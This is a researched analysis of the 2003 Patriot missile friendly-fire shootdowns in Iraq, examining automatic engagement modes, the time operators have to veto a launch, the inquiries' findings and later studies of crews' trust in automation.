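# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the seconds an operator has to veto an automated engagement

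## How a Patriot battery decides to fire, and where an operator can stop it

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. These cases of friendly fire, or fratricide, still matter because Patriot can pick a target and launch at it without a human command, leaving the crew little time to stop it. The US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no time in seconds. How much judgment the crew can exercise in the time available depends partly on what they can see and which controls they can reach.

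### The battery, its crew and the battalion above them

A Patriot battery is a group of trucks and trailers around a single radar. The U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes a radar that steers its beam electronically instead of rotating its antenna. The antenna finds and follows targets and guides the battery's missiles, but it covers only the sector it faces. Up to eight launchers stand around the radar. Each holds four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which explode near the target, or sixteen of the smaller PAC-3, which strike it directly.

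A Patriot battery needs about 90 soldiers, but during an air battle the only part with anyone inside is the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Two people work side by side at radar consoles, and a third runs the radios. The tactical control officer identifies tracks, checks the rules of engagement and approves targets. The tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, gives the launch command. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) assigns one console to starting and monitoring engagements and the other to making sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

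Several batteries, up to six in the 1987 organisation, answer to a battalion. The battalion's command post has consoles nearly identical to the batteries' but no radar of its own. Its computer combines the tracks from all the batteries into one picture for a tactical director and an assistant. The computer also resolves conflicts over a track's identity, ranks the threats and works out which battery should take which target. The ranking leaves out tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles such as the Scud. Above the battalion are a brigade and then the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units.

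### From detection to intercept

Public documents describe the order of events in some detail but give almost no timings. The Army keeps the numerical settings in a classified manual, and its open manuals predate the software that the batteries used in Iraq. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives durations for three stages of an engagement, which total 50 to 100 seconds before launch. It does not give a source for each figure, so the figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

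First, software steers the radar through its search sector. When it has a stable track on an object, it opens a record, puts a symbol on the consoles and notifies the battalion. The crew can shrink the search area, for instance by dropping its short-range or long-range part, but the U.S. Army warned in 1987 that this could delay or prevent detection. Bertuccelli allows 20 seconds for detecting a launch, with help from other sensors such as AWACS radar aircraft.

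Next the computer classifies the track as a type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The software does this using values and weights that the crew or the battalion loaded before the battle. On the console the operator can call up the track's altitude and threat level, a table of its data and the history of its flight path. He can also assign the track an identity or drop it. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual lists these controls but none for correcting the type. An operator who thinks the computer has mistaken an aircraft for a missile can relabel the track as friendly, drop it or block the shot.

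Determining whether an object is friendly is a separate step, done mainly through IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery's radar set sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer. The operator can also send a query by hand, change the IFF settings or switch the function off. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile, shows how replies are interpreted. Stinger's interrogator first tries Mode 4, the encrypted military code, and a correct reply marks the aircraft as a positive friend. If that fails, it tries Mode 3, where a reply marks only a possible friend. With no valid reply to either, the aircraft is classed as unknown. Patriot's equipment is different, but it also relies on a query and a reply, so a broken transponder, a wrong code or a faulty interrogator leaves the battery without a valid reply, just as an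 enemy aircraft would.

Standing orders then determine what the battery may do about an unknown track. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only on a formal order or in self-defence. An anti-radiation missile is by definition an attack on the battery, so wrongly classifying a track as one can allow a shot that "weapons hold" would otherwise forbid.

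The computer now ranks the eligible targets in what the 1987 manual calls the to-be-engaged queue, which both consoles display. If the battery cannot engage the top target at once, the software may move to the next. The operator can engage a target by hand at any point. Bertuccelli puts this whole middle stage at 10 to 60 seconds. During it, the officer, with the assistant's help, verifies the launch, looks at the predicted impact point and confirms the target's identity. Of the three stages he times, this is the only one that consists mainly of human work.

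A switch determines how the battery engages the target at the head of the queue. In semi-automatic mode, no missile leaves unless the assistant selects the target and presses the engage button. If the battalion orders the shot, its operator's command appears as an alert on the battery's console, and the battery's assistant still has to acknowledge it and press the button. In automatic mode, the computer engages targets from the queue by itself. In both modes, the computer then picks a launcher and loads guidance data into the missile, for which Bertuccelli gives a further 20 seconds.

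After launch, the radar picks up the missile and the control station steers it towards the target. A PAC-2 then sends what its own receiver detects back to the ground, where the computer works out the final corrections. A proximity fuse sets off its warhead. The PAC-3 uses its own small radar for the last part of the flight. The crew can still act during the flight, but Bertuccelli's timings end at launch. The U.S. Army gave the console three override buttons, and two cruder measures have a similar effect.

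| Control | Before launch | Once a missile is in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage hold | Blocks automatic launches at that target | No effect listed |
| Cease fire | Blocks engagement of that target | Missile flies on |
| Hold fire | Blocks engagement of that target | Sends the missile a destruct command |
| Radar transmission off | Ends search, tracking and IFF queries | Destroys every missile in flight |
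| Launchers to standby | No launch until the crew returns a launcher to ready | No effect listed |

Once a missile is on its way to an aircraft, "hold fire" saves it, but the similar-sounding "cease fire" does not. Switching off the radar also saves the aircraft, but leaves the battery unable to detect incoming threats, perhaps during a real attack.

### Why a weapon built against aircraft could fire by itself

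The Army began work on what became Patriot in the 1960s, to replace its Hawk and Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles, and formed the first Patriot battalion in 1982. The system had an automatic mode from the start. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the mode's origin in *Patriot Wars* (2017). An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a defence against long-range nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

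Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, and its computer ran the battle once a person had given the go-ahead. Patriot works lower down, in airspace shared by friendly and enemy aircraft, and Hawley argues that the chance of misclassifying or misidentifying a track is considerably greater there. He calls the engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. His early studies supported the view that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats, and when the Army first fielded Patriot, it directed crews not to use that mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and because some Cold War situations might have called for it.

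New software in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, and the PAC-2 missile followed in time for the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley judges that the details of such an engagement are too complex, and the time too short, for a person to take a direct part. Bertuccelli's estimates support this. He puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. At the slow end of his estimates, detection, checking and launch preparation would take 100 seconds, roughly half of an Al Samoud's flight. Several missiles arriving together would make the problem worse. Bertuccelli also points out that a missed warhead might kill thousands, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people.

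The case for automation against ballistic missiles is therefore strong, and Hawley accepts it for mass attacks. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to shape an engagement as it unfolds, short of stopping it. In 2003 commanders tried to create a middle setting by leaving batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby.

Some batteries in that war were in what Hawley calls tactical ballistic missile automatic mode. If the name means what it appears to, a battery in this mode would need a person's approval to fire at a track the software classed as an aircraft, but not at one it classed as a ballistic missile. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with a human needed only for the final launch decision. That fairly describes semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode even the launch needs no human decision.

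### Consent, veto and the veto window

The two modes correspond to a common distinction in the debate on automated weapons. A system with a person *in the loop* cannot fire without that person's *consent*. With a person *on the loop*, the system selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches, and the operator has a *veto* that he must use in time to stop it. Hawley uses "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, in which an operator sets goals, monitors a machine and intervenes when necessary.

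The difference between consent and veto is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is confused, distracted, or waiting for the battalion to answer the radio. A battery that he can only veto will launch, while one that needs his consent will hold fire, which is safe for a friendly pilot but dangerous for anyone under an incoming Scud.

The *veto window* is the time between the moment the operator is shown a pending engagement and the last moment at which he can stop it. For Patriot, neither end is fixed. The window could start when a track first appears on the console, or only when the computer places it in the queue. It ends at launch if the operator uses "engage hold", but shortly before the intercept if he uses "hold fire". "Hold fire" therefore adds some seconds of interceptor flight that none of Bertuccelli's figures include.

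His numbers still allow a rough estimate for a ballistic missile. If the crew first sees the track once detection is complete, it has 30 to 80 seconds before launch, made up of the 10 to 60 seconds he estimates a crew takes to check a target and 20 seconds of launch preparation. The actual window may be shorter, because in automatic mode the computer doesn't need to wait for the crew to finish checking. To veto the launch in that time, an operator has to notice the track, doubt the computer's label, look for evidence against it, perhaps call the battalion, and press the right button.

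In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, published a ten-level scale that many writers still use to classify how humans and computers share control. At level one a human does the whole job, and at level ten the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it is programmed to. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six it carries the action out unless the human stops it first, and at level seven it acts and tells the human afterwards. Patriot's automatic mode is level six. Its semi-automatic mode is about level five, or slightly lower, since the operator can depart from the computer's order of targets.

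The wording of level six has changed. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. In the version Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the human has a restricted time in which to veto it. Patriot in automatic mode fits the later wording much better. Neither version specifies how much time, so an operator with ten minutes and an operator with ten seconds are both at level six. If the window closes before a competent operator could have found the error, the operator is in practice at level seven and is only told that the battery has fired.

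## What the official inquiries found about the three incidents of 2003

Three official bodies examined Patriot's friendly-fire record in Iraq and published only summaries of their findings. The Royal Air Force held a Board of Inquiry into the loss of its Tornado. US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, investigated both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. The summaries do not appear to state whether the consoles were in automatic or semi-automatic mode when the missiles were fired.

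Whether an operator approved each launch, failed to veto it or did not expect it has to be inferred from the wording of the inquiries' summaries and from press accounts of uneven quality. The crew who shot down the Tornado most likely approved a launch they should have refused. In the F/A-18 case, a battalion-level officer gave an order that led to the launch, and the battery may then have fired by itself. No public account describes a Patriot launching at the F-16.

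### The Tornado, 22–23 March

Accounts date the loss of the Tornado, serial number ZG710, to either 22 or 23 March, and both dates are right. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Board of Inquiry's findings, gives the time as 2348 on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The first time is evidently Greenwich time, since Kuwait is three hours ahead. The ministry's casualty notice, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003), also used the earlier date.

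Main, the pilot, and Williams, the navigator, were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait in the second of two Tornados. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF transponder before engine start and found it working. Williams checked its switches at the proper points in the flight, and the crew kept to the published speeds and heights for the return. Main had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot missile struck.

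The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado started down, its flight path matched the Patriot software's profile for an anti-radiation missile, and the console showed the symbol for one coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF, got no reply and launched in self-defence. According to the Board, they had about one minute to decide. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the whole sequence from classification to destruction at three minutes but cites no source. If both figures are right, the other two minutes or so presumably included the missile's flight.

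The Board of Inquiry traced the wrong label to the values loaded into the computer, which were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. It thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no air-defence role in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew that took the Tornado for an aircraft would therefore have had no reason to fire at it. But once the software had labelled it a missile aimed at the battery, self-defence rules applied, and the Board of Inquiry found that those rules did too little to prevent a friendly aircraft from being treated as a missile.

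The IFF query was a weaker safeguard than it looks, because Patriot's software already counted the lack of an IFF reply among the features that marked a track as a hostile missile. The Board concluded that a reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented both the classification and the launch. So when the crew saw the missile symbol and then got no reply to a query, the lack of a reply wasn't independent evidence that the track was a missile. A crew that treated it as separate confirmation would have counted the same transponder failure twice.

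Early press reports blamed the airmen for not switching the transponder on. The Board rejected this, concluding that Williams had not disabled it, by accident or on purpose. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission, although an RAF air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. The Board thought the most likely explanation was a power supply failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

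The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes at the battery, which the Board counted as a contributory factor. It is unclear how much difference Mode 1 would have made, because if the transponder had lost power, it might well not have replied in that mode either. The Ministry of Defence did not address this point.

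The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The Board thought that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Cove adds that the other Tornado's transponder was working. A shared display would have shown the supposed missile as one of a pair of aircraft on an approved route.

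The Board called this isolation of a battery from its battalion "autonomous" operation, which can happen in either engagement mode. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot had been "in autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that it fired without human involvement.

The British documents are fairly clear that the crew wrongly consented to the launch. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, that they had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had delayed. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, a master's thesis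 at MIT, reconstructed the same order of events, in which the crew launched after the computer classified the aircraft and the query went unanswered.

The evidence for an automatic launch is weaker, but it comes partly from Hawley, who knew the system well. He wrote in the Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling Armed Robots* that the fratricides involved an armed robotic system "used in automatic mode", but he did not distinguish between the shootdowns in that passage. Student slides on MIT OpenCourseWare also include a note that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode, but the slides are dated 13 May 2004, the day before the British findings came out.

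The ministry's phrase "decide whether to engage" most naturally means that a person had to approve the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, though it does not completely rule out a Patriot crew that let an automatic launch go ahead. On the more natural reading, the Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had done nothing for a little longer. But the Board found that the Army had taught its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training dealt with generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms.

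Central Command released its conclusion at the same time as the British. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. They found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline.

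The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it found a much wider range of causes. Five of its eight contributory factors concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules for anti-radiation missiles, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries stood or where their missiles were likely to fly. These findings are compatible with Central Command's, since a crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft by following bad rules, but someone who read only the American statement would think that a transponder caused the accident.

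### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, 24 March

On 24 March, a day after the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Central Command's account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar locked on to the jet, and the pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. A Central Command spokesman said investigators were looking for changes in procedure that would protect aircrews and Patriot crews.

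It isn't clear how close the battery came to firing. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), an item on a military news site, repeated a Washington Post report that the battery had "apparently" locked on and prepared to fire. A lock alone doesn't show that a battery is about to fire, because Patriot tracks every object before deciding whether to engage it. Pilots over Iraq had grown used to Patriot locks. An article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes crews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed AWACS aircraft to get a Patriot battery to break its lock.

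According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was in a position to consent to an engagement or veto one, whatever the battery's mode was supposed to allow. But StrategyPage named no source, and the lack of casualties has a simpler explanation. An unnamed defence official told AFP, in a story published as Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. The two accounts could both be true, but the claim about automatic mode needs better evidence.

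The Defense Science Board described the incident in one sentence, saying that a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile system. The Air Force also maintained that the pilot had not known it was a Patriot. Lambeth quoted another F-16 pilot, who remarked that the Army now had one less radar to target them with. No inquiry appears to have published anything more on the case.

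According to the official account, the pilot made much the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews. An instrument indicated a threat, he had reason to think that waiting was dangerous, and he fired at friendly forces. Because a person controlled the weapon throughout, the case doesn't support the idea that misidentification under threat happens only with automated launchers.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

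US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot missiles hit his aircraft near Karbala. Central Command dates this to 2 April. A user-contributed Aviation Safety Network entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, so the official date may follow Greenwich time, as the Tornado's does. Central Command took some days to acknowledge what had happened. Early reports conflicted on whether Iraqi or friendly fire was to blame, according to Fox News' *CENTCOM* coverage of the statement.

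Some Patriot crews knew before the invasion that their consoles could show missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, recounted an incident from his time with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers at headquarters were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the false tracks matched nothing in the sky. Raytheon's trainer on site could not reproduce them, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

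Riggs also found that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, and that nobody had warned units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's internal paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms the substance of this, listing among the campaign's problems that Patriot sites across the theatre did not share information about the anomalies they had seen. It also acknowledges that training and interoperability problems may have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents.

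Central Command published its summary of the F/A-18 investigation in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, the Information Coordination Central, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. With each report the operators grew more confident that they were all seeing one hostile missile. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

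Central Command did not explain why three groups of people made the same mistake. They may have made it partly because their judgments were not independent. The command post relies on the batteries' tracks, so when it confirmed the missile it was partly repeating what a battery had sent it. The second battery had its own radar but presumably ran similar software with similar criteria, so if one battery's computer classified White's flight path as a missile's, the other's might easily do the same. Everyone involved could have taken this agreement for strong corroboration, though most of it came from a shared weakness.

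Riggs had told much the same story ten months earlier, citing unnamed Army sources. He had left the unit before the event and did not witness it. He said the console at Echo Battery showed a highly credible ballistic missile, tracked by several batteries, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position, and that the command post confirmed it. Central Command later agreed with him on the missile label, the apparent corroboration, the threat to the battery and the decision at the command post. This agreement is some reason to take the rest of his account seriously, especially the details Central Command left out.

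The most important of those details is the order itself. According to Riggs's sources, an officer at the command post told Echo to bring its launchers up to "operate", which led to the automated launch of two missiles. According to the Post, Central Command said the command post ordered the launch outright. Both versions could be true if Echo was one of the batteries that commanders kept in automatic mode with launchers on standby. An order to ready the launchers could then also be an order to fire, because the computer would engage as soon as it had a launcher available.

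The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* gives a third version, in which an operator fired the missiles after receiving approval. That would mean two people consented, one at the command post and one at the battery, as in semi-automatic mode. The entry wrongly attributes Patriot to the US Navy, so it is weak support for anything the other sources do not confirm.

Someone at the command post certainly made a decision, so the shootdown was not purely a failure to veto. If Central Command's version is complete, someone one level above the battery wrongly consented to the launch. If Riggs is right, consent and veto were both involved, because the officer's order removed the only barrier to an automatic launch and Echo's crew could then stop the missiles only by intervening within seconds. Neither account settles whether the officer understood the order as a command to fire. Riggs describes the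 crew as euphoric once the target disappeared from the screen, so there is no sign that the launch was an unwelcome surprise to them.

Later writers have used the case to support opposite conclusions. Hawley counted it among the failures of a system in automatic mode. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, listed the shootdown as an operational example of fallible human judgment. The public record has too little detail to rule out either conclusion, and if Riggs's version is accurate, both would be partly right.

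Nobody has published the length of the veto window. Riggs explains that the operators had at least one quick way to expose the error, which was to press a tab showing more data about the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone had checked. Neither his account nor the Post's mentions an IFF query, so it remains unknown whether the battery sent one and whether White's transponder answered.

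Later the same night, while White's flight leader was still in the air, the Patriot screens changed the label on his aircraft from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, received orders to launch, but its officers waited, looked at the flight data and held fire. Riggs's sources attributed this to Alpha's position further to the rear, which gave it more time. The next day Echo's console displayed fifteen ballistic missiles while the battery was out of contact with the command post. Echo had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did not fire. The sources believed that these tracks were also friendly aircraft.

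These two cases suggest that operators could resist the computer when they had time to check a track or a reason to doubt it. But the accounts come from one reporter's anonymous sources, and Alpha's officers may also have felt less threatened because they were farther away. A crew 100 miles away has less reason to fire than one that expects a missile to hit it within seconds.

Central Command took no disciplinary action but, unlike in the Tornado case, did not clear the soldiers entirely. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators had found violations of standard launch procedures, a finding the Post did not report. According to NBC, the published summary gave no further detail, so it is impossible to tell whether following the procedures would have saved White. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings before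 their release, and his spokeswoman said she did not know its outcome.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A Defense Science Board task force assessed the Patriot system as a whole from August 2003 to June 2004. In its report, it called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success" and recommended changing how crews operate the system. Different figures support the two conclusions.

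Patriot succeeded against ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force declared eight of the engagements successful based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. The ballistic missiles caused no damage or deaths. The task force conceded that they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991. It added that their short range, and the need to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons, had made them harder targets than their speed suggested.

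This record covers only missiles heading for the defended areas. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot crews had not fired at another six because of where they were due to land. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* noted that the Army's own history of the campaign did not fully explain why Patriot had failed to target several missiles fired at US forces and Kuwait. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information counted 23 Iraqi launches in that history, and in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) she called the claim of a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". The task force's figure of nine out of nine describes how well Patriot hit what it fired at, not how well the force as a whole protected people on the ground.

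The failures involved friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while up to 40 American fire units (a fire unit is roughly a battery) and 22 from four allied nations operated. The task force estimated that friendly objects outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to 1 and that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to occur somewhere.

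If Patriot's software had wrongly shown just one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would have been right about friendly aircraft 99.975 percent of the time, but it would still have produced about ten false missiles over the campaign. Only nine real missiles came, so an operator looking at a missile symbol would have faced roughly even odds that it was a friendly aircraft. This is only an illustration, because the true error rate is not public, many sorties never came near a Patriot, and others passed several batteries. The false tracks that Riggs saw, including some with no aircraft behind them, would have made the odds worse. In the actual campaign, two of Patriot's eleven known engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

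The task force judged that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for these conditions. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that operators had learned to trust the software. It acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but Iraq never mounted one. The phrase "largely automatic" describes how crews worked in general and does not establish which mode any particular battery was in. It could equally describe a crew in semi-automatic mode that approves whatever the computer recommends.

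The task force also identified two problems outside the battery. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had resolved to fix it. This was a broader complaint than the British one, which concerned a faulty transponder on one aircraft. The second was that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably exchange tracks and match them up. A battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion as its closest connection, and sometimes even that link was weak.

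For the battery itself, the task force recommended a protocol that would give operators more oversight and control of major system actions, supported by new software, displays and training. For the longer term it looked to MEADS, a successor system with radars covering every direction and better connections to other defences. Patriot was due to develop into MEADS by about 2015. The task force also expected future wars to be harder than this one, with Patriot facing aircraft and missiles at the same time. That makes the recommendation difficult to carry out, because more operator control takes time and a heavier attack would leave less of it. The published summary does not estimate how long an operator needs to make a sound decision, or how many missiles could arrive together before human approval became impractical.

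### What changed in theatre

The changes made during the war are poorly documented. Trench Art, retelling Lambeth's history, reports that US commanders barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers on fully automatic and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF modes because they were more reliable. The Army promised to fix the system. The article describes these steps after the F/A-18 shootdown, but it gives no dates and doesn't quote an order, so the exact scope of the ban is uncertain. The ban might, for example, have allowed automatic engagement of ballistic missiles in an emergency.

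There is little sign of a quick response to the Tornado shootdown. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement as the false tracks accumulated. White's father told Riggs that his son's squadron had no warning beyond the news that a Patriot had destroyed the British aircraft. Shortly before his death, White wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

How much the ban on automatic mode would have helped depends on which account of each launch is right. If Echo Battery's launch was automatic, the ban would have required one more decision after the command post's order and before the missiles launched, perhaps leaving enough time for somebody to press the tab that showed the target's speed. The ban would probably have made no difference for the Tornado, because on the British account the crew already had to approve that launch, and they did so based on a wrong symbol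 and an unanswered IFF query. Better IFF, narrower classification criteria or a working link to the battalion would have addressed that error more directly.

The British changes dealt mainly with the aircraft. The Board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of IFF failure. The Cove reports that the RAF changed its IFF checks almost immediately in 2003. Such a check might have told Main and Williams that their transponder was dead, which they had no other way of knowing, and they could then have followed the procedures for a failed IFF.

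### What remains classified or unpublished

The Defense Science Board published about three pages of findings and kept its complete report classified. According to its list of briefings, the task force heard from the Army's Inspector General and from an Air Force friendly-fire investigation, and in March 2004 it received an additional assessment of the F/A-18 incident. The published summary reproduces none of these.

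The Ministry of Defence released six pages on the Tornado and recommended that American investigators receive the Board of Inquiry's full report. It did not publish the classification criteria that the Tornado's descent had matched or a second-by-second timeline of the crew's decision. As reported in the press, Central Command's explanation of the F/A-18 shootdown omits the engagement mode and the nature of the procedural violations.

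In the F/A-18 case, even the classified files may not show how many seconds passed between the command post's order and the launch, which would be the most useful number. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Before the war, soldiers had complained to his team that the recorders kept breaking down and that spares were scarce.

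## What later studies found about trust, training and organisation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane sent an email asking how a Patriot crew could become vigilant at the right moment. He commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air-defence school, and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Official boards had already examined both shootdowns in detail, so Vane wanted to know instead how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost bound to happen. He suspected his crews of "absolute trust in automation". The email reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, who told his director that the shootdowns had not surprised him.

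### An assessment from inside the Army

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the laboratory's staff answered Vane. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) Over the summer and autumn of 2004 they read papers from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot training and operations. They briefed Vane that October, then wrote a series of technical reports on automation, system design and training.

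Their analysis is best read as informed expert judgment. They had unusually good access, since some of the board papers were classified and still are, but they ran no experiment and did not compare crews with different amounts of training. They worked backwards from two cases that had gone wrong and diagrammed the causes. Hawley does not say whether they spoke to the soldiers who fired, and he describes the diagram as a broad explanation, not a step-by-step account of what the operators did.

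The experts also had reasons to expect what they found. Vane had called the problem misplaced trust before the work began. Hawley had warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". His research note *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, published by the Army Research Institute in 1994, also shows that his interest in the problem predates the war. Having expected an accident for a decade, he may have been quick to see his own explanation in it.

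Others came to similar conclusions. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the crews' training, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control soon after Vane's briefing. Their agreement gives these conclusions some support, but all three groups studied the same two shootdowns and probably many of the same documents.

### Two out of eleven

Vane considered the rate of friendly-fire engagements unacceptable. The laboratory put it at 18 percent, since two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft. In 2017 Hawley wrote of two out of eleven "ballistic missile engagements", which is imprecise because the software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

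The percentage is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The chance that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft on a given flight was much lower, about two in 41,000, or 0.005 percent. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired ninety at the defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had intercepted them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent, even though the same three airmen would have died and the crews would have been no better at their jobs.

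The eleven engagements leave out the F-16, because no Patriot is known to have fired at it. They also leave out every time a crew saw a false missile track and held fire, as Riggs's sources said Alpha and Echo batteries did. Measuring how often crews caught the computer's errors would require counting those occasions too, and nobody has published a count.

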